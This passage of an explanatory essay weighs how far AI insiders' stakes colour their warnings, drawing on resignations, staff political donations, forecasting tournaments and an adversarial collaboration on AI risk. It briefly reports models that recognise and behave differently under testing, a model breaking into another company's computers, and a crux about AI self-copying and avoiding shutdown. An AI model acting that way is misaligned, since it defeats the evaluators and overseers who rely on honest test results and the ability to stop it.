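*Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* records that by May 2024 Kokotajlo had confirmed he still had his vested equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Kokotajlo therefore did not lose $2 million, but an observer judging his sincerity should go by what he expected when he refused. He wrote afterwards of "the equity I gave up", which suggests that he expected to lose it.

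He said he refused because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. His refusal is good evidence that he took the issue seriously, but it doesn't suggest that he knew of a particular hidden danger at the company.

Kokotajlo may have had other motives. simeon_c opened the discussion by suggesting that AI safety funders reward him with money or recognition, and another participant thought that anyone who had signed an agreement like the one he refused should probably not lead an AI safety organisation. Refusing is good for a career among people who think that way, and Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. But those suggestions came after he had left, and he could hardly have counted on a reward worth $2 million.

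Because of the exit agreement, the silence of other people who left OpenAI in those years was also very little evidence that nothing was wrong. Someone who stood to lose most of their savings by speaking out would probably have kept quiet whatever they had seen.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave something up by leaving Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares. Someone who merely disliked the job would probably have stayed the two months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

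He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared for the future because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That is an argument about incentives, which an outsider can assess about as well as he can. But he was speaking from firsthand experience when he said that models detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work.

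He was also speaking as a witness when he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he would have heard how colleagues at both talked in private. Those colleagues could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger. But if he is right that they are sincere, builders' warnings are not just marketing, and the observer in the example should move some way from 12% towards 36%.

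Coxon has gained a lot of attention, and Nolan reports that he addressed the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November. He could not have known that his posts would spread so far, and the attention also brought the backlash that Johnston studied. It is unclear which way his remaining OpenAI shares might bias him.

Company size also matters because, among Anthropic's thousands of staff, someone would be fairly likely to resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Company size would be a much weaker explanation for dozens of people leaving before their shares vested.

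### OpenAI staff who gave against their president

Fearn (2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. Its founders created it partly to oppose Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund. Other OpenAI employees gave directly to politicians. Transformer's *OpenAI*, a page in its election tracker, lists 19 contributions to Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and 18 to Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. The 37 contributions totaled about $103,000.

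The seven gave about $31,000 each on average, or about 2% of OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee in 2025, which Quartz reports was $1.5 million. The donors could lose much more if they got the stricter rules they wanted. If those rules cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, an employee with a $1.5 million award would lose $150,000. But each donor must have known that a single donation would hardly change the chance of that happening.

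The employees who donated took little formal risk at work, since OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that employees may donate in a personal capacity. But federal filings name donors and their employers, so any colleague can look up who gave money to defeat the president's candidates. The donors may have lost some goodwill with colleagues but gained some with those who agreed with them.

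One of the donors, research engineer Cerón Uribe, gave WIRED another reason. After four years of working on ways to reduce AI's harms to society, he feared that "all that research will have gone to waste" unless it led to rules that bind companies. That motive is respectable, but wanting his own work to matter is also a non-financial interest.

The donations show that some people with OpenAI shares want more regulation. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous the donors think AI is, because someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might give just as much. Donations from Anthropic's staff are weaker evidence still, because *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that those staff followed their chief executive's politics, so they didn't have to go against anyone they worked for.

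### Tests, incidents and forecasts

An observer can avoid many of these questions about motives by looking for evidence that people with opposite interests can check. Rivals and critics can rerun tests on a released model, as Epoch did with o3. If an investor in the company and a campaigner against it get the same result, neither stake can easily explain it. But Coxon's remark about models recognising tests is a reason for caution, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test may give every honest tester the same misleading result.

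Incident records are useful because they describe things that have already happened. When a model breaks into another company's computers, the victim has its own evidence and no reason to flatter the developer. Totals are less reliable than individual cases. The incident monitor run by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has an entry for Coxon's resignation, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), with a summary written by AI. Anyone who counted entries to find out whether AI was becoming more dangerous would be including a resignation, and would also be measuring how much the press was writing about AI.

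Forecasts with dates let an observer judge people by their accuracy, whatever their stake. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that had since occurred. The experts, the more worried group, did a little better on the Olympiad. This supports their judgment about the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

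Kokotajlo has a track record too. In 2021 he published the blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", and the journalist Kevin Roose wrote in 2025 that "a number of his predictions proved prescient". A proper assessment would also count the predictions that did not. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with horizons of two years or less, so even an excellent record is weak evidence that someone can forecast the year 2100.

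People with no stake on either side would be ideal judges, but they are hard to find among those who know the subject. Superforecasters come close, but they have to learn about AI from people who usually have a stake.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI sceptics and worried specialists together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, grew out of a 2022 tournament in which neither experts nor superforecasters had persuaded the other group. The median expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

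The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had argued well for their view. The other 11 participants were all specialists, whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

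The project lasted eight weeks. The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, meaning developments by 2030 that would change their estimates of the long-term danger. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants and staff came up with some 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions drawn from these ideas and spent about an hour on each of four more rigorous questions.

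Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 changed as follows:

| | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six cited the response of governments and society as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to take AI risk seriously. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. The discussions seem to have persuaded very few people.

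In a survey at the end, each group could give the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other used, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Nor did the two groups disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even that small gain depends on both trusting METR, which is a good reason to care about its independence.

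The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. They disagreed about timing, with the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

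The study did not measure anyone's stake, so it can't show how far interests caused the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that motivated reasoning may have played a part. They also found that one of the most informative developments for each group would be its own peers changing their minds. Following peers is sensible if they have seen new evidence, but it is another reason not to count a group's members as independent witnesses.

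Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and much of the sceptics' reading, including a series by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Such a funder would presumably have wanted the sceptics to become more worried, but they hardly did, so the funding gives little reason to doubt the main result. Anyone who doubts it can rerun the analysis using the forecasts and code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*.

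The study's bigger weakness is its sample of only 22 participants, all chosen for their strong views. Other adversarial collaborations have done somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. An observer would learn more from a panel of superforecasters picked at random, without first being asked their views. They would read material chosen by both sides and be paid the same whatever they concluded.

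The two groups may disagree less about policy than about the size of the risk. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. An observer who agrees can support some precautions without deciding which group to believe.
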